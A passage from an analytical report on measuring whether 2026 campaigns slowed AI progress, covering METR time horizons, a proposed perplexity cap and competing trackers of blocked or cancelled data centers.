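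The pace may also differ on the work people actually do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam found that the gap was widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. This could be interpreted as a slowdown, or equally as a sign that real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

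A more basic limitation is that METR's chart covers only some public models. In May METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, explaining that it has too few staff to test everything. A flat stretch on the chart could mean that development slowed, that companies did not release their best models, or that METR lacked the staff to test newer ones.

### How long a delay would have to be

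If all frontier development stopped for a time d and then resumed at its old pace, every later horizon would arrive late by d. On any given date after the restart, the horizon would be 2^(−d/D) times what it would have been, where D is the doubling time. With a three-month stop and a 3.6-month doubling time, that is 2^(−0.83), or 0.56. The horizon would be about 44 percent lower, so on the date it was expected to reach 27 hours, it would be about 15.

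| Length of delay | Fall in the horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Fall if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 11% | 6% |
| 1 month | 18% | 9% |
| 3 months | 44% | 26% |
| 6 months | 69% | 45% |
| 12 months | 90% | 70% |

A fall of 44 percent, from 27 hours to 15, would be well within METR's usual range of error. METR (2026) explained in a January post on the measure's limitations that its error ranges have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A model whose true horizon is 27 hours could therefore be measured at anywhere from about 13 to 54 hours.

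The ranges get wider for models near the limit of what the tasks can test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from 5.3 to 12 hours takes about four months, and going from 12 to 66 takes almost nine. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help measure models that capable.

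Reasonable choices about method can also change a measurement as much as a three-month delay would. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in March using only the tasks it had kept private, the figure fell by 40 percent, from just under 12 hours to a little over seven. METR suspected that this happened because it had few long tasks, several of which happened to suit that model.

To detect a delay, a researcher also needs to know what the horizon would have been without it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Although she is among the best-informed forecasters, her middle range alone spans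 about five months of progress at the current pace. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several growth curves, which would make any projection even less certain.

If the expected horizon were known exactly, a delay would have to last about 3.6 months to push a single reading outside a factor-of-two range. If the expectation can also be wrong by a factor of two, independently of the reading, the delay would have to last about five months. A three-month halt to all frontier development, which would be an extraordinary victory for the movement, might therefore not show clearly on the chart.

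Using many models helps somewhat. METR notes that errors partly cancel when it compares models, because they have all attempted the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is therefore helpful for detecting a lasting change of pace, but less useful for detecting a single delay, which lowers all later horizons without changing the doubling time.

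If the doubling time went from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the expected horizon would be twice the actual one after about seven months, and the ratio would keep growing. A movement that permanently halved the pace could therefore expect to see evidence within about a year, provided METR kept its tasks comparable.

Capability also rises in jumps, when new models are released. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about five hours to about twelve. A quarter with no such release is normal, even when nobody has slowed down.

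### Capability indices and the choice of scale

Other indicators combine many tests into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic uses its own version. These indices cover a wider range of tasks than METR's, but much of the recent acceleration may still be in the kinds of work METR tests. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and cautioned that it might not extend to other tasks.

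METR used Anthropic's index in a report on the company, published on November 5. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress since that month had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, although METR considered the cause uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's broader estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is wide enough to hide a considerable effect. If campaigners had held the pace to twice the old rate instead of two and a half times, METR's estimate could not have shown it.

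The same report also shows how much measuring the speed of AI development depends on access to internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no change in the underlying rate. The internal models rule that out. METR saw them because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic had some of the most important evidence redacted.

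Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organization. In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Even by the October account, Google DeepMind was keeping a steady pace, not slowing down.

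Differences between companies affect any index that follows whichever model is best. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that the ECI's slope had roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI, then in the lead, had sped up. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got a later version of the jump that OpenAI got from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If so, METR's finding need not mean that AI is now speeding up AI research.

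If campaigners slowed the company in second place, an index that tracks only the best model wouldn't change. If they slowed the leader, the index would fall only to the runner-up's level. A record of each company's progress would be a better test of a campaign against one developer.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each unit represents the same amount. Claims about "faster" and "slower" progress then depend on which proxy someone plots. METR's time horizons have the same weakness. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

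Measuring a slowdown in months avoids part of this difficulty. To say that models reached a certain level four months late, a researcher has to define what counts as reaching it, but not how far it is above the previous level. The researcher still has to estimate when models would have reached it without the slowdown.

### Computing power and capital spending

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, attracts campaigners because it depends on physical chips that somebody could count. But compute is only an input, and companies keep learning to do more with the same amount. If a developer doubles its training efficiency, it can get roughly the result that would have taken twice as much compute before. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes elsewhere attributes a large part of the recent acceleration to such gains.

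It is also hard to say which computing counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition for a future law or voluntary agreement. They want cuts to the counted total to slow progress substantially, even when companies rename projects to avoid having them counted. They accept that the definition will sometimes include harmless work, because leaving out work that speeds up AI would be worse. Without such a definition, a company could report less "training" while moving the same chips to experiments that improve its next model.

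Data on capital spending are easier to obtain, since listed companies report it every quarter, but spending is less directly tied to the speed of AI development. It pays for data centers that serve existing users as well as for research, and companies commit much of it long before the buildings open. Spending might fall because lenders grew nervous or chips got cheaper, and it might keep rising for a year or more after a campaign had begun to discourage new projects. When a town blocks a data center, the decision affects spending first and AI capabilities later, if at all.

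### The halts of 2026

Stopped releases and withdrawn models are easier to see than any change in a trend, and there were several in 2026. Whether public pressure contributed to them and what they delayed are separate questions.

In the clearest case, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October). The models already existed, so the order by itself delayed customers' access for 19 days but did not delay development. It might also have slowed Anthropic's research if it kept the company's own staff from using the models. Even a complete 19-day halt at every developer, however, would lower the horizon by only about 11 percent, far too little for METR to detect. In the same period,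 OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which again restricted who could use a finished model.

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra came from inside the company. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so customers waited two to six weeks longer than planned and received a later version. This looks like a short delay, unless fixing the problem took researchers away from making models more capable, but it would count as a victory in a tally of cancelled models.

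One halt did affect development, if OpenAI's account is right. On November 30 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier. To estimate how many months of progress were lost, an outsider would need to know how long the pause lasted, which training runs it covered, and what the researchers and chips did in the meantime. OpenAI had an interest in appearing responsible, though admitting that it had fallen behind schedule is unlikely to have pleased investors.

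Late releases can also make progress look slower than it is. While a company holds a model back, its researchers can use that model to build the next one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the resulting store of capability that the public has not yet seen an overhang. METR's public chart would flatten during the wait and then jump at release. Someone who read the chart only up to the flat stretch would mistake a delay in release for a slowdown in development.

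A late release may still be worthwhile because it gives testers time and keeps a possibly dangerous product away from users for a while. Campaigners can reasonably claim these benefits, but a movement that wants to slow the race between developers should record them separately.

### A ceiling measured by perplexity

In the same November 30 essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web summarized the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued for using it on November 22.

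During *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score the model by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then averaging over the whole text. This average is the *loss*, and its exponential is the perplexity. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

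OpenAI measures its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

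Perplexity has two advantages as an indicator. It reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so it captures efficiency gains that a count of training compute misses. OpenAI has also published perplexity figures from its internal models, which gives outsiders data they rarely get.

But perplexity would have been a badly misleading measure of recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. A campaigner watching perplexity alone would have concluded in 2025 that development had nearly stopped, and a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have barely constrained developers. The flat stretch could partly be measurement error, since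 OpenAI's held-out sample is small and the company changed how its models split text into tokens. After GPT-5.2 the curve falls steeply, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead still, so the September pause had no obvious effect on the curve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on December 4 along with his objections. The central problem, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a third OpenAI model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss.

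Kaplan also objects that once the number became a limit, companies could game it and would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the wait to find better training methods. The companies' figures are not currently comparable because each uses its own private code. Kaplan has a commercial stake in any limit on his company, but OpenAI has the same stake, and Pachocki had already conceded that the measure leaves out later training and is hard to compare between developers.

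Larsen and colleagues describe how a company might game the limit. It could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, and it would comply with any perplexity limit. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary engineering choices. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think a flawed standard that people can improve is better than none, and that even a temporary slowdown would give people useful time.

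How much time a cap would gain depends on how quickly models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this by fitting the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download to their perplexity and release date. With perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore cut the pace to about half at best, with a range from 35 to 75 percent of the original speed. He treats halving as the most a cap could achieve because developers in his data were free to improve pretraining as well, and under a cap they would put that effort elsewhere. He also doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models.

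If a cap halved the pace and time horizons responded in the same proportion, METR could detect the change within about a year. A movement would learn much less from the announcement of a cap, because the limit might be too high to matter or companies might ignore it. On December 7, Pachocki was still urging rival companies to agree on a stopping point. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see whether a developer had reached a limit and what it did next, including with unreleased models.

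## Counting blocked and delayed data centers

An abandoned data center is the most concrete sign that a movement has physically slowed AI. Companies need chips to train and run models, the chips need a building with a lot of electricity, and the building needs permits from public bodies, which keep records of their meetings. Campaigners can point to a specific site, developer, date and size. Size is usually measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough to supply roughly a million American homes.

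Published counts differ widely. For July to September 2026, one tracker found about $130 billion of canceled projects and another about $64 billion. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis audited places with moratoria (temporary legal halts to construction) and found only three projects that were likely to be late. These figures could all be right, because they measure different things.

### What each tracker counts

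Data Center Watch, a research project of the firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which might still go ahead. The tracker's first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and listed $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so delayed projects made up more than 70 percent of the total value.

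Heatmap Pro, the market-intelligence arm of the news site Heatmap, uses a narrower definition. It counts cancellations that follow sustained local opposition, which it finds by continuously surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a total of at least $260 billion for the year through the end of September, about half of it from the third quarter. Heatmap Pro also counts contested projects, a much larger group that numbered more than 270 in April, according to Energy Central.

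Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, counts a data center project only if opposition directly caused a refusal, a political reversal or a stall (Gutierrez, 2026, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*). It excludes projects that failed for lack of a grid connection. A project must also have at least 100 MW of announced load or an explicit AI purpose. Relae counted 16 such projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they were worth about $64 billion and that seven ended in formal denials, four in zoning bans and five in withdrawals by developers.

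Relae is less strict about outcomes. Of the 46 projects it had collected by May 2026, Gutierrez classes 14 as stalled and three as withdrawn and revised. (The categories add to 47, so one project probably appears twice.) Relae also counts the data center park in Peculiar, Missouri, as a $1.5 billion project blocked by a zoning ban, although the developer had no active application when the aldermen voted.

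*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's cumulative total since 2024 as $271 million. The correct figure is almost certainly $271 billion, since Relae had already counted between $137 billion and $172 billion by May and then added $64 billion in a single quarter.

The trackers are also not independent of each other, so when two agree on a number, one may have taken it from the other. Relae drew on Data Center Watch to find its cases. Its report also says that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 others in early 2026. Those figures add up to more than 51, so they can't all describe Relae's own 46 projects. The report's footnotes cite Heatmap, whose *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* gives the same 25 for 2025.

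All three have a commercial reason to find opposition important. Data Center Watch sells its reports and project-level data, Heatmap Pro sells intelligence on local disputes, and Relae advises companies, which its report urges to engage communities earlier. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of data center construction to technology companies and investors. It has a good incentive to be accurate because its customers lose money if it misses a real delay, but it also gains when it can show that cheaper estimates are wrong.

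| Tracker | What it counts | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed by opposition | 75 projects, about $130 billion (January to March 2026); 45 projects, $68 billion (April to June) |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancellations after sustained opposition | At least $260 billion (January to September 2026), about $130 billion of it from July to September |
| Relae | Large or AI-specific projects stopped or stalled by opposition | 16 projects, about $64 billion (July to September 2026) |
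| SemiAnalysis | Capacity in moratorium areas likely to be late | About 2.3 of 21 GW, in three projects (October 2026, without the Texas pause) |

### What a canceled billion is worth

The dollar totals are what developers said they would spend, often over many years, not money anyone has lost. Where a developer gave no figure, Relae estimated one from the project's size, at $12 million per megawatt or $1,750 per square foot. It left 11 projects out of the total because it had no usable size for them.

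Developers also tend to announce the full eventual size of a project, and a partial retreat can be counted as a complete loss. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, a developer cut its plan from 1.7 million square feet to 1.5 million, and the smaller version went forward. Relae sized the project by the original plan. At Relae's usual rate, that plan comes to about $3 billion and the cut to about $350 million. In Tucson, Amazon's cloud division left a project at the city level, but the project then advanced under the county.

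At Relae's rate, Heatmap Pro's $260 billion would equal about 22 GW, compared with the 4.7 GW or more that CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reported for 2025. Whether 22 GW is a lot depends on the total it is compared with. It is about 2 percent of the more than 1,000 GW that large new customers have requested from American utilities, though most of those requests are for data centers that nobody will build. It is also more than half of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027, but most of those buildings are already under construction, so a zoning vote can't stop them.

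Heatmap offers a third comparison, the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest this year. That figure isn't comparable with the $260 billion in cancellations, which covers several years of spending, much of it by developers outside that group. The ratio between them, nearly a third, therefore doesn't measure the share of the boom that was canceled.

The trackers' definitions explain some of the differences between their figures. Relae's projects average $4 billion each and Data Center Watch's about $1.7 billion, which is consistent with only Relae leaving out small projects. The definitions do not explain why Heatmap Pro's third-quarter total is twice Relae's. A few very large projects could account for that difference, but identifying them would require comparing the two lists project by project.

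### An imaginary project, from announcement to opening

Suppose a developer announces a $3.6 billion, 300 MW campus in a rural county. Residents organize, and the county adopts a six-month moratorium. Then either the developer withdraws before the county votes, or the county approves the campus and it opens a year late because the transformers did not arrive on time. The trackers' definitions imply the following entries.

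| Stage | Data Center Watch | Heatmap Pro | Relae | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | None | None | None | Too early for its near-term forecast |
| Residents organize | An opposition group, but no blocked project | Contested | None | No change |
| Six-month moratorium | Delayed | Contested | Stalled | Delayed only if the project needs an approval during the pause |
| First ending: developer withdraws | Blocked | Canceled | Withdrawn | No change |
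| Second ending: transformers are late | No new entry | No cancellation | No new entry | Delayed |
| The campus opens | The published total for the earlier quarter still includes it | No cancellation | The same | Delivered capacity |

The opposition trackers record changes early in a project, when residents have the most influence, while SemiAnalysis records them later, when the developer has money at stake. In the first ending, three trackers would record a loss of 300 MW or $3.6 billion, but SemiAnalysis would record nothing.

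### The claim that half of 2026's capacity was canceled

The most quoted statistic about the slowdown in building came from Sightline Climate, a data firm, rather than from any of these trackers. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported the firm's estimate that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. The reasons Axios gave included limited power, a shortage of grid equipment and growing local opposition.

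The claim became stronger as it spread. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis trace the American version to a Bloomberg article of April 1, which used Sightline's data to describe the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, other outlets were reporting possible delays as cancellations. In late July, Network World still used the milder wording in its headline, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026).

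Knuhtsen and colleagues object mainly to the denominator. Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 and found only about 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis used satellite images and found more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest technology companies alone. It concluded that Sightline was mostly tracking large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of what the big technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

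Many of the supposed delays were also to schedules that nobody could have met. The company Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus that would open its first 300 MW in 2026. Its website had little beyond a contact button, and satellite images showed no building work. A tally based on the announcement will count 300 MW as delayed, and a campaigner who cites it will take credit for stopping a project that was not under way.

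Real projects are also delayed, often for reasons other than opposition. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Late suppliers and slow installation of the cooling equipment extended this to ten or eleven months.

### Why most canceled projects were speculative

In the same article, SemiAnalysis argues that opposition mostly stops projects that were still only plans. Announcing a data center is easy, but building one can take more than four years from the purchase of land. SemiAnalysis starts to take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a source of power and approved permits. Most of the canceled projects had no equipment on order, no agreement to connect to the grid and no prospect of opening in 2026. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, also found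 that cancellations typically come during land acquisition, zoning and planning. In the cases it described from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure.

Texas gives some idea of how many proposed data centers are speculative. In April the state's grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large new customers, nearly five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Data centers accounted for at least 357 GW, of which SemiAnalysis considered 311 GW phantom demand. If the canceled projects in Heatmap Pro's count were equally speculative, less than 3 GW of their 22 GW would ever have opened had they not been canceled. They were probably less speculative, because a developer who reaches a zoning hearing has usually done more than file a request for power.

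Some of the developers that lost were serious. Google, acting through a shell company, wanted to build a data center campus costing about $1 billion in Franklin Township, Indiana. It withdrew minutes before the decisive council vote in September 2025, avoiding the one-year wait that would have followed a denial. SemiAnalysis would answer that companies like Google hold land in many places and move rejected projects elsewhere, so they still build the capacity.

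SemiAnalysis's evidence that opposition hardly matters is also partly circular. Its near-term forecasts leave out projects that have not cleared early hurdles such as permits. If residents stop a campus planned for 2029 at the zoning stage, the forecast doesn't fall, because the campus was never in it. The forecast is good evidence that opposition has not affected the buildings due in the next year or so, but weak evidence about later ones.

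### A funded project that opponents helped to delay

Knuhtsen and colleagues give the best counterexample to their own argument, a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The campus is part of Stargate, the program that builds data centers for OpenAI, and was publicly scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026. In June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast for first power to 2029.

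Oracle had planned to generate its own electricity with gas turbines at two plants. Each plant would have emitted just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter permitting begins. The state's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March it postponed its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to change the filings. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but also need gas.

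The pipeline that would carry the gas also met opposition. The State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. Staff at the federal energy regulator objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and environmental groups intervened in the case. In May the regulator opened a full review, and the pipeline company said in sworn filings that it had no workable alternative route.

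SemiAnalysis says organized opposition slowed every step. But the emissions problem and the missing sign-off would have existed without opposition, and Oracle made things harder by relying on a single pipeline that hadn't been built. The residents and environmental groups probably contributed to the delay, but nobody can say how many months of it they caused.

Heatmap Pro's total would not include the New Mexico campus, because no one has canceled it. The campus may still matter more to the pace of AI development than dozens of the projects in the total, since it has a builder, funding and a leading AI developer waiting to use it.

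### Three replies to the October audit

SemiAnalysis audited how much data center capacity the moratoria were delaying. In September, its analyst Maya Barkin estimated 1.5 of roughly 20 GW. By mid-October, the figure was 2.3 of 21 GW, or 11 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or they came at the wrong time, for example when the project already had its approval or would not need one until the pause ended.

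The audit contradicts the opposition trackers less directly than that headline suggests, because it covers delays from moratoria, whereas most of Relae's third-quarter projects ended in a denial or a withdrawal. Opponents can also reply in three ways to the claim that they have barely affected construction.

One reply is that the totals leave out projects of undisclosed size. Heatmap reports that only about 60 percent of data center projects disclose their planned investment, so it considers its total an undercount. In Relae's collection, only 15 of 46 projects disclosed an electrical capacity, and those 15 came to about 8.2 GW. Missing sizes do make the totals too low, but inflated announcements make them too high, and nobody has measured which error is bigger.

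Another reply is that the most effective opposition may prevent anyone from proposing a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists local governments that acted before any application arrived. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month one after developers approached neighboring towns. If developers now avoid such places, trackers will record no blocked or delayed projects there. But SemiAnalysis points out that many moratoria cover places where nobody wanted to build. When Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, less than 5 MW was planned in the state. A developer's list of the sites it rejected would help settle whether moratoria deter projects, but developers have little reason to publish one.

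The third reply concerns timing, and SemiAnalysis now accepts much of it. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is already under construction, but most of the 62.2 GW it forecasts the country will add in 2028 is not. Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of those 2028 additions. In August the state began auditing requests to connect to its grid, and on September 21 it stopped issuing the environmental permits that data centers need for on-site power. The October audit did not include the Texas pause.

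Barkin and colleagues call a long Texas freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. If the freeze ended soon after the grid operator's report, planned for December 10, it would have lasted about three months. If the state waited for new laws to take effect, the freeze could last close to a year. The 2.3 GW is therefore a fair estimate of what local moratoria had delayed by October, but it is a poor basis for predicting how far opposition might set the industry back by 2028.

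### Customers, transformers and governors

Developers stop projects for many reasons and may not state the real ones publicly. In June the developer Crusoe said it had paused a data center in Wyoming. *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company had failed to win customers for the site, including Google. In North Carolina, a developer withdrew a 250 MW project, citing zoning changes that had delayed construction. Fortune (2026) noted that residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings. If their pressure produced the zoning changes, both the pressure and the changes help explain the withdrawal.

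Diode Ventures, the developer that had wanted to build in Peculiar, dropped a project in East Texas in July 2026. The company blamed Governor Greg Abbott's tougher stance on data centers in rural areas, but the headline of the article reporting this, *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026), credited residents. Here too, both explanations could be right if the backlash changed the governor's mind.

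A list of cancellations also leaves out the projects that opponents failed to stop. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. The share of opposed projects that are canceled is more informative than such a list. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled, although some of the others are still in dispute.

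Shortages of power and equipment are the largest rival explanation for data center delays. Korolov (2026) wrote in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints were delaying even more projects than moratoria were. In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years. Important electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and one component of large transformers takes three to five years.

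A data center can't open until the last thing it needs arrives, so holding up one requirement doesn't always delay the opening. Suppose a campus would get its permits in January 2028 and its transformers that July. If opponents held up the permits for six months, they would not delay the campus, and if they held them up for nine, they would delay it by three. To credit opposition with a delay, a researcher would need the dates of everything else the project was waiting for, which announcements seldom include.

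Equipment shortages can also reduce the effect of blocking a data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the big manufacturers' order books are full for three or four years, so a canceled order goes to the next buyer in line. As long as construction is limited by equipment, blocking one campus may let another get its transformers sooner. The residents have still kept the building out of their town, but total computing power may hardly change.

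### From lost megawatts to slower AI

In *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027. At that rate, the 2.3 GW in the October audit is about 17 days of growth. Even if AI progress depended only on data center capacity, a 17-day delay would be too short to show in METR's time horizons.

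The Texas freeze could matter more. If all of the roughly 18 GW that Texas was due to add in 2028 came a year late, American capacity would end that year about three and a half months behind schedule. The actual delay would probably be much smaller, because some projects already have the permits they need and others could wait briefly without finishing late.

Neither estimate directly measures a slowdown in AI progress. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more computing power to bring faster progress, but they also think that memory and processor chips could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If chips are scarce, their owner can install them elsewhere when a data center is blocked or delayed. A developer short of computing capacity might also keep its research going at full speed by raising prices or limiting how much customers use its models.

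On the other hand, the leading companies rely on a few giant campuses for their most advanced models, so a long delay at one of them could hold back a developer more than the campus's share of national capacity suggests. The New Mexico campus might be such a case, depending on what OpenAI meant to do there and what other capacity it can find. The most direct evidence would be a training run that a developer postponed or made smaller because a building was late. That wouldn't appear in permit records, but the evaluators now working inside the AI companies might be able to see it.

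## Law and community control: from being consulted to being able to refuse

Many local campaigners want a say over what companies build near them. The test for this aim is whether the people affected had the legal power to refuse, which can't be measured in megawatts.

### What community control means

*Community control* means that affected people, or a body answerable to them, have the binding legal power to approve, refuse or set terms for a technology. Campaigners and officials often describe weaker arrangements in similar words. In a *consultation*, officials ask people what they think and then make the decision themselves. *Disclosure* gives people information but no power to decide. Under *state regulation*, an agency may protect a community with limits that the community can't change.

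*Public ownership* is a separate matter, because a government can own a technology without giving the people it affects any say. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read the county's documents about the software and found no sign that those families had taken part in the consultation.

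Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969 when American cities were arguing over urban renewal, provides the usual way to rank such arrangements. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, *manipulation* and *therapy*, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three, *informing*, *consultation* and *placation*, let people receive information, give their views, and perhaps sit on a committee where officials can outvote them. Arnstein called these three tokenism. Citizens begin to have real power at *partnership*, where they share decisions through negotiation. With *delegated power* they hold a majority or a veto, and with *citizen control* they run the program themselves. Community control covers roughly the top three rungs.

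The ladder ranks how much power people have, but it doesn't define who belongs to the community. Data Center Watch reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior had full control over its own land but no power over the project it was worried about.

### Counts of bills and laws

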